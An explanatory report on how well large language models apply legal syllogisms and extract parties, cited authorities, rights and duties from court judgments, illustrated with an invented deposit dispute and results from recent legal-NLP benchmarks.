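# Can large language models reliably perform legal syllogism and identify entities and rights in court judgments?

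## The legal syllogism and what a court judgment contains

A legal syllogism is an argument that applies a legal rule (the major premise) to the facts of a case (the minor premise) to reach a legal result (the conclusion), usually a statement about what one person owes another. Courts in much of the world justify their decisions in roughly this form. Large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in response to a request, can produce arguments in the same form, and people have started to use them for legal work. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, describe judges using them to sort incoming cases and review drafts, lawyers using them for research and contract review, and members of the public using them to understand statutes.

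A model has to identify the parties, their rights, the facts and the governing rule, and then apply the rule to the facts. It can fail at one of these tasks and still reach the right answer, so Hu and colleagues want tests to cover the reasoning as well as the result, and to assess constraints such as fairness separately.

### A worked example: the late list

Under an invented tenancy rule, a landlord must return the tenant's deposit within 30 days of the end of the lease, unless the landlord sends the tenant an itemised list of damage within that time. A lease with a deposit of 1,200 euros ends on 1 March, and the landlord sends a list on 10 April.

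As a formula, with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the major premise reads:

deposit held ∧ lease ended ∧ ¬(itemised list sent within 30 days) → landlord must return the deposit

The minor premise is the set of facts, in enough detail to hold them against each condition. Lawyers call that comparison subsumption, and here it runs as follows:

1. The landlord holds a deposit of 1,200 euros and the lease ended on 1 March, so both positive conditions hold.
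2. Thirty days from 1 March end on 31 March.
3. The list went out on 10 April, which is day 40. It came ten days late, so the exception does not apply, however detailed the list may be.
4. The landlord therefore had to return 1,200 euros by 31 March.

In the conclusion, the tenant has a right to 1,200 euros from the landlord, and the landlord has a duty to pay it. This right and duty are the same relation described from each party's side. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld called such pairs correlatives.

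These premises do not cancel any claim the landlord may have for the damage itself under some other rule, so a model that wrote "the landlord has lost any right to compensation" would be going beyond the rule it had applied. A model might also order repayment of the right sum because the list lacked detail. That argument would be worthless, since the facts include nothing about how detailed the list was.

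### IRAC and the German four-step form

Students in common-law countries (England, the United States and others whose courts build law through their own decisions) learn to set out legal analysis as IRAC: Issue, Rule, Application, Conclusion. IRAC adds the legal question to the start of the syllogism and gives the application, which the syllogism leaves implicit, its own heading. But IRAC has no separate place for the facts, as Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Judgments to Issues*. They added one when they built a system for extracting the reasoning of Italian tax courts.

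German law students write in four steps: *Obersatz* (the rule to be tested), *Definition* (what its elements mean), *Subsumtion* (applying those elements to the facts) and *Ergebnis* (the result). In *BenGER*, a set of German-law test cases for language models, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) describe this as the German version of the syllogism that underlies statutory reasoning across civil-law countries, whose law rests mainly on codes. The German version adds the definition step. That step seems unnecessary in the deposit case because day 40 is late on any reading. But if the landlord had dispatched the list on 30 March and the tenant had received it on 3 April, the result would depend on whether "sends" means dispatch or delivery, and an answer without a definition would skip the only difficult point.

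| Syllogism | IRAC | German form | Deposit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (question left implicit) | Issue | *Obersatz* | Must the landlord return the deposit despite the list? |
| Major premise | Rule | *Obersatz* and *Definition* | Return within 30 days unless an itemised list goes out in time; what "sends" means |
| Minor premise | (no heading of its own) | Facts, which the examiner supplies | Lease ended 1 March; list sent 10 April; 1,200 euros |
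| (step left implicit) | Application | *Subsumtion* | Day 40 is later than day 30 |
| Conclusion | Conclusion | *Ergebnis* | The landlord owes the tenant 1,200 euros |

The German form is an exercise in opinion writing, in which the conclusion comes after the reasoning. German judges state the result first, but the opinion style dominates legal training. Zimmermann (2022) writes in *Legal Methodology in Germany* that law faculties give it more weight than general theory of legal method and teach students to organise an opinion around the claims that might be available. Nagl and colleagues see a particular danger here for language models, because their fluent prose can hide a missing *Subsumtion*. An answer could state the deposit rule, carefully define "sends" and conclude that the landlord must pay without comparing the two dates.

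### Where the syllogism fits less neatly

Even in a statutory case, much of the work is establishing the premises. The legal philosopher Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, illustrates this with a murder case. Whoever commits murder goes to prison for life. Whoever kills treacherously commits murder. Whoever knowingly exploits a victim's unsuspecting and defenceless condition in order to kill kills treacherously. Whoever kills a sleeping person who has taken no special precautions knowingly exploits such a condition. The accused killed such a person, so the accused goes to prison for life. The deduction is valid, but only the last premise describes the case. Three of the others are claims about what words mean, and a defence lawyer could attack any of them.

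Alexy separates internal justification, which shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, from external justification, which shows that the premises deserve acceptance. Alexy argues that the deduction is useful even if all the real decisions fall in the external part, because it shows which premises the result needs and therefore which ones require argument. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (2025), a survey, applies this point to language models, noting that finding the rule and establishing the facts both require reasoning before any syllogism. A second rule may also apply and lead to a different result. Lawyers then need further rules to choose between the two, such as the rule that a special provision displaces a general one.

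Precedent complicates the legal syllogism further. In a common-law system an earlier decision can bind later courts, so the major premise may have to come from a judgment instead of a statute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives a well-known example, in which a woman fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it, and the manufacturer was liable to her although they had no contract. The case could be read as laying down a rule about drinks, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure if its maker is careless. Courts seldom state the rule of their decision explicitly, and when they do, the wording does not bind later courts, so someone has to construct the rule from the judgment as a whole.

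Later courts can also distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because of a further fact. Suppose a court has ruled that a person who receives trust property through a breach of trust, and without paying for it, must give it back. In a later case the same facts hold, but the recipient has also relied on the gift, for example by using it as security for a loan. The later court may let the recipient keep the property, provided its narrower ruling retains the original factors and would still produce the original result in the earlier case. A plain syllogism doesn't allow this, because its conclusion follows whenever the premises are true, and an extra fact changes nothing unless the rule already mentions it.

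The two families of legal systems differ only in degree, though. Zimmermann notes that statutes are a growing source of law in common-law countries and that whole areas of German law rest on case law.

Open standards are the harder problem. Courts that review interference with constitutional rights commonly apply a proportionality test, which asks whether the measure is suitable for its aim, whether it is necessary, and whether the gain justifies the harm. The last question requires weighing. Alexy discusses a German case in which the satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A regional court of appeal awarded him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression. It found damages for "born Murderer" disproportionate because the phrase, part of a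 running joke about many people's names, did the officer only moderate or even slight injury. It allowed damages for "cripple", which it considered a serious injury.

A court cannot reach "serious" or "moderate" here through a chain of definitions. Jürgen Habermas had objected that such weighing has no rational standards. Alexy replies that courts give intelligible reasons for their gradings, and that balancing has its own formal structure, which resembles arithmetic as subsumption resembles logic. A critical response, *Balancing, Subsumption, and the Constraining Role of Legal Text*, accepts that balancing can be rational but argues that rationality differs from external constraint, and that Alexy plays down how interpreting a fixed written text differs from weighing principles. That objection has force for anyone checking a machine's work, because a reader can compare an answer about day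 40 with the words of the deposit rule but has much less to compare with an answer that grades an insult as "moderate".

### What a judgment contains

The layout of judgments varies by country, and sometimes by court, but most contain the same kinds of material. Suppose the tenant sues for the 1,200 euros, loses, and appeals.

- **Parties.** The heading names the tenant and the landlord and gives each a role. The tenant was the claimant at first instance and is now the appellant.
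- **Procedural history.** The court recounts what happened in the litigation so far, including the lower court's dismissal of the claim.
- **Submissions.** Each side's version of events and its legal arguments. The landlord says that the list went into the post on 25 March.
- **Facts found.** What the court accepts as having happened, from admissions and from evidence. It looks at the postmark and finds that the list went out on 10 April.
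- **Issues.** The legal questions the court has to answer.
- **Reasons.** The rule, its interpretation and its application to the facts found.
- **Order.** What the court commands: the landlord is to pay 1,200 euros and the costs of the case.

A German civil judgment presents this in four parts, as Maxeiner explains in *Imagining Judges that Apply Law* (2009): a caption, the decision with the relief ordered, a section called the *Tatbestand*, and the grounds. The *Tatbestand* contains the parties' claims and assertions and, in Maxeiner's words, "is not a finding of facts", but it looks like an account of the facts and can mislead an unwary person or machine. The findings come later, in the grounds, where the court starts from the undisputed facts, weighs the evidence on the rest, and then applies each element of the rule.

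The difference can reverse a result. If a model takes the landlord's date of 25 March from the submissions, it will conclude that the list went out on day 24, that the exception applies and that the tenant loses, even if every later step is correct. But a model can't simply ignore the submissions, because under German procedure a court treats an assertion as admitted when the other side does not contest it. An allegation can therefore become an established fact without any evidence, and the only way to tell whether it has is to follow the course of the dispute. Legal citations need the same caution, since Piccioli and colleagues found that parties in Italian tax cases cited statutes and decisions that the court did not necessarily use in its own reasoning.

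One judgment also tends to contain several syllogisms. The court in the deposit case may have to decide whether the appeal arrived in time, then whether the landlord owes the money, then who pays the costs. Each question has its own rule and relevant facts, so Piccioli and colleagues use the legal issue as their unit rather than the whole judgment. Within an issue, syllogisms may form a chain, in which the conclusion of one is the minor premise of the next. For example, the list counts as sent on the day it was posted, so the landlord sent it on 10 April. A list sent on 10 April is late, and without a timely list, the deposit is due. Piccioli and colleagues considered extracting such chains but decided against it, because finer steps would make the extraction more ambiguous and harder to reproduce.

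They also caution that legal theorists dispute whether judges follow syllogisms, and that the reasoning in actual tax judgments is often implicit, fragmentary or mixed with procedural matters. Maxeiner, who is much more confident in the method, still describes judges going back and forth between statute and facts until the two fit, so the decision looks like an orderly syllogism only after that work is done.

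Researchers have nonetheless found the syllogism useful for dividing up their tests. *LAiW* (Dai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) sorted 14 Chinese legal tasks by their place in it. For example, recommending the applicable statute belongs to the major premise, recognising the elements of a case to the minor premise, and predicting a charge or a prison term to the conclusion. The 2023 models wrote fairly convincing complete answers but did poorly on some of the basic tasks. They were much weaker than current models, but the result is still a good reason to score the parts separately.

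### Precision, recall, F1 and agreement

Suppose a judgment cites ten statutory provisions. A model lists eight, and six of those eight are really in the judgment. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of correct items that the model listed, 6/10 or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

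F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A model that correctly listed one of ten provisions and nothing else would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.10. The ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18. When items fall into classes such as persons, courts and statutes, some studies pool the items from all classes before computing F1 (micro-F1), and others compute F1 for each class and average the results (macro-F1). Macro-F1 makes failure on a rare class much more visible.

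F1 weights all items equally, even though some matter more to a court than others. If one of the four missing provisions contains the exception that decides the case, finding the other nine is of little use.

For judgments of quality or outcome there is often no answer key, only other people's opinions, and so studies measure agreement. Raw agreement flatters. Say that a lawyer and a model each read 100 decisions and record who won, that each records "landlord" 80 times and "tenant" 20 times, and that they agree on 84. Two readers who handed out those labels at random in the same proportions would agree on 68 by luck (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, the most common chance-corrected measure, is the agreement beyond luck as a share of the most that was possible:

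κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

In Nagl and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini, acting as a model grader (a language model that scores written answers), reached a kappa of 0.60 with human graders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Whether that is good depends on how well human graders agree with each other, which in German law is not very well. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by 6.47 points on average.

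### Three senses of "reliable"

People who call a legal tool reliable may mean that it is right on average, which is what precision, F1 and accuracy measure. A model that decides 95% of deposit disputes correctly still gets 50 in every thousand wrong, and the average doesn't show which ones.

They may mean that the tool gives the same answer when someone repeats the question. Piccioli and colleagues got different output from identical judgments even though they ran the model DeepSeek V3-0324 with a fixed random seed and its temperature at zero, a setting meant to remove random variation in the choice of words. Repeatable answers can also be wrong, for example if a model always counts the 30 days from the wrong date.

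Or they may mean that a checker can catch the errors. Whether it can depends largely on the kind of output. If a model lists a statute as cited in a judgment, a program can search the judgment for it, and Piccioli and colleagues built a filter that removes references it cannot find this way. They had no comparable check for free text, such as a summary of the court's reasoning, because that would take another language model, which might also invent things. In the deposit case, anyone with a calendar can catch a miscounted deadline in seconds. If the list had gone out on time and the model had accepted "kitchen damage, 400 euros" as itemised, someone would have to redo the legal analysis to know whether the model was right.

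## Identifying parties, judges and cited authorities

Before a model can work out who owes whom 1,200 euros, it has to know who the parties are. Suppose the tenant in the deposit case is Marta Weber and the landlord is a company, Lindner Immobilien GmbH. Weber sued, lost and appealed. A model reading the appeal judgment has four things to do:

1. Find the span, meaning the exact words that name something. "Lindner Immobilien GmbH" is a correct span and "Immobilien GmbH" is not.
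2. Label its type, such as person, company, court, statute or earlier case.
3. Link the mentions of the same thing. "Lindner", "the landlord", "the company" and "the respondent" all refer to one company.
4. Assign the party role. Weber is the appellant and Lindner is the respondent.

Entity recognition in the narrow sense means finding and labelling spans, and most benchmarks test only that. But understanding the outcome of a case also requires knowing each party's role. Suppose Weber is the appellant, Lindner is the respondent, and the judgment ends with "The respondent is to pay the appellant 1,200 euros." A model that swaps the roles would get the payment backwards, with Weber paying Lindner. Its output would still get a perfect F1 for entity recognition, because every name belongs to a real party and has the right spelling and type.

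Judges raise the same problem. An appeal judgment may name the judges who heard the appeal, the judge whose decision was appealed, and the judges who wrote the decisions it cites. The label "judge" fits all of them, but only those who heard the appeal made the order.

### Linking the mentions

Researchers call the linking step coreference resolution. *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2025) defines it as linking mentions and grouping them into clusters that each stand for one entity. A search for "Lindner" would miss "the company", and the judgment might also discuss a second company that inspected the flat.

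The same report on the shared task, a competition between systems, cites five studies from 2023 and 2024 in which large language models did worse than programs built for coreference. Those studies used older models and were not about law. There is little evidence from legal texts, and according to *Inside CORE-KG* (2025), no known earlier work had tested large language models on coreference in them.

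Long documents make linking harder, because a system often has to split them into chunks and the full name may appear only in the first. *LINK-KG* (2025), a system for legal texts about human smuggling, keeps a running list that maps each alias to one main name. It works through the documents one entity type at a time. A model extracts the entities from every chunk, the system updates the list, and another model uses the finished list to rewrite the chunks, replacing aliases with main names. This keeps "the company" on page 30 connected to a name on page 1, but a wrong entry in the list would spread to every chunk.

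### Appeals, anonymised names and several parties on one side

Parties gain new roles when a case is appealed. Weber, the claimant, is the appellant because she lost at first instance. If she had won, Lindner would have appealed and Weber would be the respondent. A model that treats "appellant" as a synonym for "claimant" will label Weber correctly in the first situation but not in the second. The appeal judgment also often uses the old role names when describing the earlier proceedings, so old and new role names can appear on the same page.

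*Vichara* (2026), a system for predicting and explaining Indian appeal decisions, extracts the appellants, the respondents and the present court as separate fields. It also records whether each decision mentioned in the document came from the present court. Without that flag, the lower court's dismissal of Weber's claim could be mistaken for the result of her appeal.

*The Judge Variable* (2025) comes fairly close to testing whether a model connects an outcome with the right party. Llama 3.3 70B read French child custody rulings and recorded whether the appeal court had placed the child with the father, the mother or both. Over four runs its F1 ranged from 0.90 to 0.97, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for human annotators. The model's advantage was larger on the trial court's outcomes, which were harder to extract. These are strong results for a model of that age, but custody cases also make the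 task easier, because "mother" refers to the same person whoever appeals, whereas "respondent" can mean either side.

Anonymisation can help or hinder a model in identifying parties. Dutch courts publish many decisions online and, according to *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025), replace the names of individual litigants with neutral terms such as "plaintiff" and "defendant". These terms show each litigant's role, but may not distinguish between several plaintiffs. The tool in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps people distinct by replacing each name with a category and a number, using the same placeholder whenever the name recurs. Its recall was just over 91%, so it can miss names. If it replaced Weber's name in the heading but missed it in the reasons, a model might count one tenant as two people.

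Anonymisation makes parties hardest to identify when it replaces everything with the same mark. If a judgment reads "XXX owes XXX 1,200 euros", no model can tell from that sentence who owes whom. Kvapilíková and colleagues, in NLL2FR's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (2025), used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract details from Slovak drink- and drug-driving verdicts. Apart from one field in which the model often kept the Slovak word, most of the values that failed their format checks did so because of anonymisation, which had sometimes replaced even dates and vehicle types with "XXX".

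Models make a different kind of error when one side has several parties. Suppose Weber and another tenant signed the lease, but only Weber appealed. An order in favour of "the appellant" then covers only Weber, and a model that has merged the two into "the tenants" will wrongly apply it to the other tenant too. *LexRel* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models extract the legal relations between parties from the facts of Chinese civil cases. Models often named the wrong counterparty when a case had several parties. The best model without extra training, o3-mini, reached a micro-F1 of only 0.382, but that score also covers the content of each side's rights and duties, so it does not isolate mistakes about parties.

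### Few tests score the role separately

Few tests from 2025 and 2026 directly measure how well models assign party roles in judgments, and the closest ones usually measure roles together with something else. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models took the qualifying exam for the Polish National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. GPT-4.1 was more than 97% accurate at extracting formal information, but that figure combines parties with dates and procedural steps, so it doesn't show how often the model confused the two sides. The models averaged below 40% on substantive analysis.

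In another paper from NLL2FR, Nan, Khoshrou and Wolswinkel tested GPT-5 on 1,101 sentences from administrative decisions, such as permits and fines, rather than court judgments. The decisions came from seven Dutch public authorities, and the model had to mark, among other things, the authority that issued each decision and the person who received it. Its F1 was 0.91 for the authority and 0.47 for the recipient.

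The recipient score varied widely with the way an authority writes. It was 0.98 for the province of Drenthe, whose decisions are letters that address the recipient as "you", and 0.05 for the Dutch competition and consumer regulator. Two law students independently annotated part of the data. Their overall kappa was only 0.47, but they agreed more often on the recipient than on any other label, so vague instructions don't explain the difference very well. The regulator's recipients have longer names, so in some of the failures the model may have found the right company but marked the wrong start or end of its name, for example "Lindner" instead of "Lindner Immobilien GmbH".

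Much smaller models did better after training on the human annotations. On 184 held-out sentences, a Dutch model that only labelled entities scored 0.82 for recipients. A version that also learned relations, such as "recipient receives permit", scored 0.98. This suggests that learning what makes someone a recipient helps, although the test sentences came from the same seven authorities as the training data.

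*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats "party confusion" as a separate error class in its benchmark for legal agents, which are models that search for law and work through a case in several steps. The class covers mixed-up identities, procedural positions, rights and obligations, such as reversing Party A and Party B or treating an agent as the principal (the person the agent acts for). This is the right category for Weber and Lindner, but the main results combine it with other substantive errors, so the overall rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't show how often either model swapped the parties.

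### Cited authorities: *IntLawNER*

The evidence is much better on identifying the laws and cases that a text cites. *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026) presents a dataset of 2,987 sentences with 8,094 labelled spans, taken from decisions of the International Court of Justice, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and resolutions of the UN Security Council. None of its seven labels covers parties, states or courts, so a high score is no evidence that a model can tell the two sides of a case apart.

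| Label | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | A numbered part of a legal instrument, such as an article or paragraph | Article 2, paragraph 4 |
| Treaty | A binding written agreement between states or international organisations, whatever its title | the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea |
| Resolution | A formally numbered decision or document of an international organisation, binding or not | Security Council resolution 1373 (2001) |
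| Domestic law | National statutes, constitutions and decrees; also EU regulations and directives | the German Basic Law |
| Case citation | A reference to a particular decision of a court or arbitral tribunal | Nicaragua v. United States of America |
| Soft law | An international instrument that does not bind states, such as an action plan | the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development |
| Court instrument | Standing rules of procedure that a court adopts for itself | the Rules of Court of the International Court of Justice |

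Some labels can be assigned from the wording alone, since "Article" followed by a number is nearly always a provision. Others depend on legal status. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is soft law, but the Maroua Declaration is a treaty because it creates binding obligations between states. A model that relies only on the word "Declaration" will mislabel one of them. This mistake matters for the syllogism because a non-binding text cannot supply a binding major premise.

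To build the dataset, Skura and colleagues filtered about 468,000 sentences down to 12,000 candidates. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 chose 3,000 of these and drafted the labels. Human review then corrected the labels and dropped 13 sentences. The test set has 605 sentences with 1,660 spans. A prediction counts as correct only if both the label and the exact boundaries match.

They tested nine large language models, which all received the full label definitions, with and without five worked examples. They also trained Legal-BERT, a small model from 2020 that had learned from legislation and court decisions, on 2,110 labelled sentences from the dataset. These are the F1 scores for three of the systems:

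| Label | Test spans | GPT-5.5, no examples | GPT-5.5, five examples | Claude Opus 4.6, five examples | Legal-BERT, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | 621 | 0.878 | 0.934 | 0.925 | 0.924 |
| Treaty | 329 | 0.816 | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.743 |
| Resolution | 296 | 0.875 | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.932 |
| Domestic law | 234 | 0.848 | 0.843 | 0.852 | 0.816 |
| Case citation | 125 | 0.606 | 0.622 | 0.614 | 0.558 |
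| Soft law | 37 | 0.441 | 0.550 | 0.708 | 0.078 |
| Court instrument | 18 | 0.788 | 0.727 | 0.743 | 0.338 |
| Micro-F1 | 1,660 | 0.827 | 0.861 | 0.873 | 0.820 |
| Macro-F1 | | 0.750 | 0.777 | 0.806 | 0.627 |

Without examples, GPT-5.5 scored 0.878 on provisions and 0.441 on soft law. Legal-BERT is as good as the far larger Opus 4.6 on provisions but nearly useless on soft law, for which its training data contained only 140 spans. Legal-BERT's micro-F1 of 0.820 barely reflects this weakness because soft law is so rare.

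The scores for rare labels are also uncertain. Skura and colleagues redrew the test documents at random 1,000 times and recorded the range that held 95% of the resulting scores. For GPT-5.5 without examples, the range was 0.852 to 0.903 on provisions, but 0.281 to 0.590 on soft law and 0.571 to 0.945 on court instruments. Its apparent decline on court instruments after it saw examples, from 0.788 to 0.727, is therefore weak evidence that the examples made it worse.

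Examples did improve results on one rare label, soft law. Opus 4.6 scored 0.175 without examples and 0.708 with five, and the two ranges (0.029 to 0.353 and 0.542 to 0.850) don't overlap. Skura and colleagues chose examples that show contrasts, such as a sentence that cites both a binding convention and a non-binding programme of action. With the same examples, the newer Opus 4.7 had a lower micro-F1 than Opus 4.6 (0.842 against 0.873), though those ranges overlap.

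Case citations are fairly common in the test set, yet the best F1, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with five examples, was only 0.697. This is partly because citations can be long and the whole string has to match. A full citation to the International Court of Justice can include the parties, the stage of the case, the date, the volume and the page. A model that leaves off the page number gets no credit, and the strict scoring counts the error twice, as a wrong span and as a missed one. A model with an F1 of about 0.6 could therefore still find most of the cited cases, and would probably be more useful than its score suggests to a lawyer who only needs to know which cases a judgment cites.

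The answer key could favour Opus 4.6, which drafted the labels and later ranked first when tested against them. After human review, 89.6% of the final spans were exactly as the model had drafted them. Independent experts in international law have also not reviewed the labelling scheme.

The drafts also show how an agreement figure can mislead. The drafts and the final labels had a kappa of 0.964 on spans with matching boundaries, but this excludes every span that Opus 4.6 missed or marked with the wrong boundaries. With those included, macro-F1 was 0.753, and F1 for court instruments was 0.044. Opus 4.6 proposed 282 court instruments, but only 8 exactly matched any of the 83 in the final labels, largely because it confused decisions in particular cases with a court's standing rules.

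Models also find citations more easily than they identify what the citations are for. Nan, Khoshrou and Wolswinkel asked GPT-5 for the legal basis of each decision, meaning the provision that gives the authority its power to act. Precision was 0.85, but recall was only 0.29. Piccioli and colleagues extracted citations issue by issue from Italian tax judgments and report precision and recall both above 70%.

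### Earlier studies

Older studies of entity extraction from judgments mostly show how fast the models have changed. Hussain and Thomas (2024), in *Large Language Models for Judicial Entity Extraction*, tested four open models on Indian judgments, using 14 labels that included petitioner, respondent, judge, lawyer and precedent. Mistral had the highest F1 at 0.638, followed by Gemma at 0.635, LLaMA 3 at 0.592 and Phi 3 at 0.544. The labels suit party roles unusually well, but the published results give only overall scores for each model. Each model's F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible for an F1 calculated directly from those two figures, so the scores are presumably averages over labels or documents.

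In *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025) treat percentages of disability and amounts of compensation in Argentine traffic accident rulings as entities. These figures also have something like a role, because a ruling may mention several percentages, from the parties' arguments or from other cases, and only one is the court's own finding.

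Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, raised LLaMA-2 70B's accuracy to 79.4%. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy before fine-tuning as 61.7%, which matches the 17.7-point gain in the results section, but its conclusion gives 58.9%. GPT-4 Turbo reached 86.1%, and the older method of searching for fixed patterns reached 39.5%. LLaMA-3 8B, a much smaller but newer model, reached 76.6% without fine-tuning, so one generation of progress improved accuracy nearly as much as fine-tuning did. All of these results come from 30 test documents.

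The more lasting finding is that the smallest model, LLaMA-2 7B, often invented a figure when a passage did not contain the requested one, and that fine-tuning improved its accuracy on such passages by about 48 percentage points. Vargas and colleagues also tried to detect invented figures by looking for words the model had assigned a low probability. They found no usable threshold, because the model sometimes gave wrong answers a high probability and correct answers a low one.

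### Wrong parties in citations

A model can also misstate the parties when it is given the correct names. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, complete and accurate information about legal sources and asked for citations in the format of the *Bluebook*, the standard American citation manual. One answer changed "Campbell v. Ins. Serv. Agency" to "Robert v. Campbell", dropping the agency and moving Campbell to the other side of the case. The paper doesn't identify which model wrote this answer.

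Other answers named the right parties but misdescribed the decision. One cited a 1909 judgment of the Kentucky Court of Appeals with the abbreviation for an intermediate court, although the Court of Appeals was the state's highest court until 1976. In another, the model reported that a higher court had reversed a Florida decision but left out "on other grounds", so a reader would think the point for which lawyers cite the case had been overturned. Another answer gave a volume and page number for an unpublished case that has neither.

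Dahl and Martínez say errors of this size are rare overall. On average the models got only 42.6% of citations completely right, but that score also penalises wrong italics and small capitals, so it is a poor measure of how often they confuse parties. The rare errors can still do damage, and a US federal court has issued an order that named the wrong parties. A program could check each name in a citation against the heading of the original case, but it would miss a citation that has both names right but in the wrong order.

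## Extracting rights, duties, claims and outcomes

A model that has correctly identified Marta Weber as the tenant and Lindner as the landlord still has to work out what each can demand of the other. Lawyers use the word "right" for several different things, often without noticing. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) explains that Hohfeld objected to this and separated four kinds of right, each with a correlative for the other party. *An Automated Framework for the Extraction of Semantic Legal Metadata* (Sleimi, Sannier and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver stopped by the police. The driver has a right to know why, so the police have a duty to explain. The deposit case contains all four pairs of rights and correlatives.

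| Position | Correlative | Deposit case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Duty | Weber has a right to 1,200 euros by 31 March, and Lindner has a duty to pay it |
| Privilege | No-right | Before 31 March Lindner may hold on to the money, and Weber has no right to immediate repayment |
| Power | Liability | Until 31 March Lindner can remove Weber's right to repayment by sending an itemised list, and Weber is open to that change |
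| Immunity | Disability | After 31 March Weber is safe from that change, because Lindner can no longer make it; the list of 10 April has no effect |

"Liability" here means being open to a change in one's legal position. It has nothing to do with owing money.

Powers are easy to confuse with permissions. Signing a purchase agreement exercises a power, since it creates an obligation to pay. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) points out that a person can have a power without permission to use it. An employee who signs against instructions may still bind the company, so a model makes a legal mistake if it concludes from "was not allowed to sign" that there is no contract.

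A privilege of doing something is the absence of a duty *not* to do it. In the example used by *The Order of Physical Law* (2025), a landowner's right means that a stranger has a duty not to enter the land, and a stranger with a privilege of entering lacks that duty. A no-right, by contrast, is the absence of a right, with no change to its content. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025), a paper in formal logic, calls this asymmetry strange. Lindner's privilege of keeping the deposit means that it has no duty to hand the money over yet, but a model could easily leave out the "not" and write that Lindner has no duty to keep it.

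### What a complete record of a right contains

To be useful in a syllogism, an extracted right needs at least five parts:

- **Holder:** Marta Weber.
- **Counterparty:** Lindner Immobilien GmbH.
- **Content:** payment of 1,200 euros by 31 March.
- **Condition:** Lindner held a deposit, the lease ended, and Lindner sent no itemised list within 30 days.
- **Source:** the tenancy rule, and the paragraph in which the court applies it.

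If a model leaves out the condition, its record suggests that landlords must always return deposits. The source of each right matters because a judgment also reports rights that only one party believes exist.

### Claimed, recognised and ordered

Suppose Weber sues for 1,500 euros: her 1,200-euro deposit and 300 euros for moving costs. The court accepts that she has a right to the deposit but rejects the moving costs. It also finds that she owes Lindner 200 euros for a broken window, so it orders Lindner to pay 1,000. The right claimed is worth 1,500 euros, the right recognised 1,200, and the remedy ordered 1,000. All three figures are in the judgment, and a model asked "How much is the tenant entitled to?" could defensibly answer with any of them.

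The court's order doesn't guarantee that Weber gets the money. If Lindner doesn't pay, Weber has to enforce the judgment, and its text can't show whether she succeeded.

A court can also dismiss a claim without deciding whether the right exists. *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models* (Ribeiro de Faria, Xie and Steffek, 2024) includes such a case from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. According to GPT-4's extraction, the tribunal awarded a worker £6,690.75 in unpaid wages but dismissed his claim for mileage expenses, because he was still employed and so could not bring a claim for breach of contract. In Hohfeld's terms, he lacked the power to bring that claim in the tribunal. The tribunal did not decide whether the employer had a duty to pay the mileage. GPT-4 reported the reason correctly,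 but a shorter summary, such as "the employer owes no mileage", would have included a finding the tribunal did not make.

### Duties and permissions for a particular person

Researchers call the language of obligation, permission and prohibition deontic modality. Detecting it for a sentence as a whole is of limited use, because the same sentence can have different legal effects for different parties. For example, "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" states an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord.

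In *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of 7,092 labelled sentences from 23 leases. Their system receives a sentence preceded by one party's name and assigns whichever of six labels apply to that party: obligation, entitlement, prohibition, permission, no obligation and no entitlement. RoBERTa-large, the best of the small language models they trained, got every label right for 76.7% of test sentences, but only 49.5% when trained without the party's name. Wording alone can't determine the label, since "shall" made up 44.6% of the expressions that annotators marked and appeared with nearly every label.

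The same model got only 48.7% of sentences from employment contracts completely right. Training it with random placeholders in place of "tenant" and "landlord" raised this to 64.7%, so part of the problem was probably that it had learned what tenants and landlords usually owe. That model is now history, but judgments differ from contracts in ways that a better model does not remove:

- In a lease, "the landlord shall return the deposit" creates a duty. In a judgment the same words may come from a statute, from the tenant's argument, from the decision under appeal or from the court's order.
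- The sentence that decides everything may be "The appeal is allowed", which names no party and contains none of the usual words. Sancheti and colleagues left out sentences that don't name a party.
- A contract can state a conditional duty and stop there. A judgment goes on to decide whether the condition holds, perhaps many pages away from the duty.

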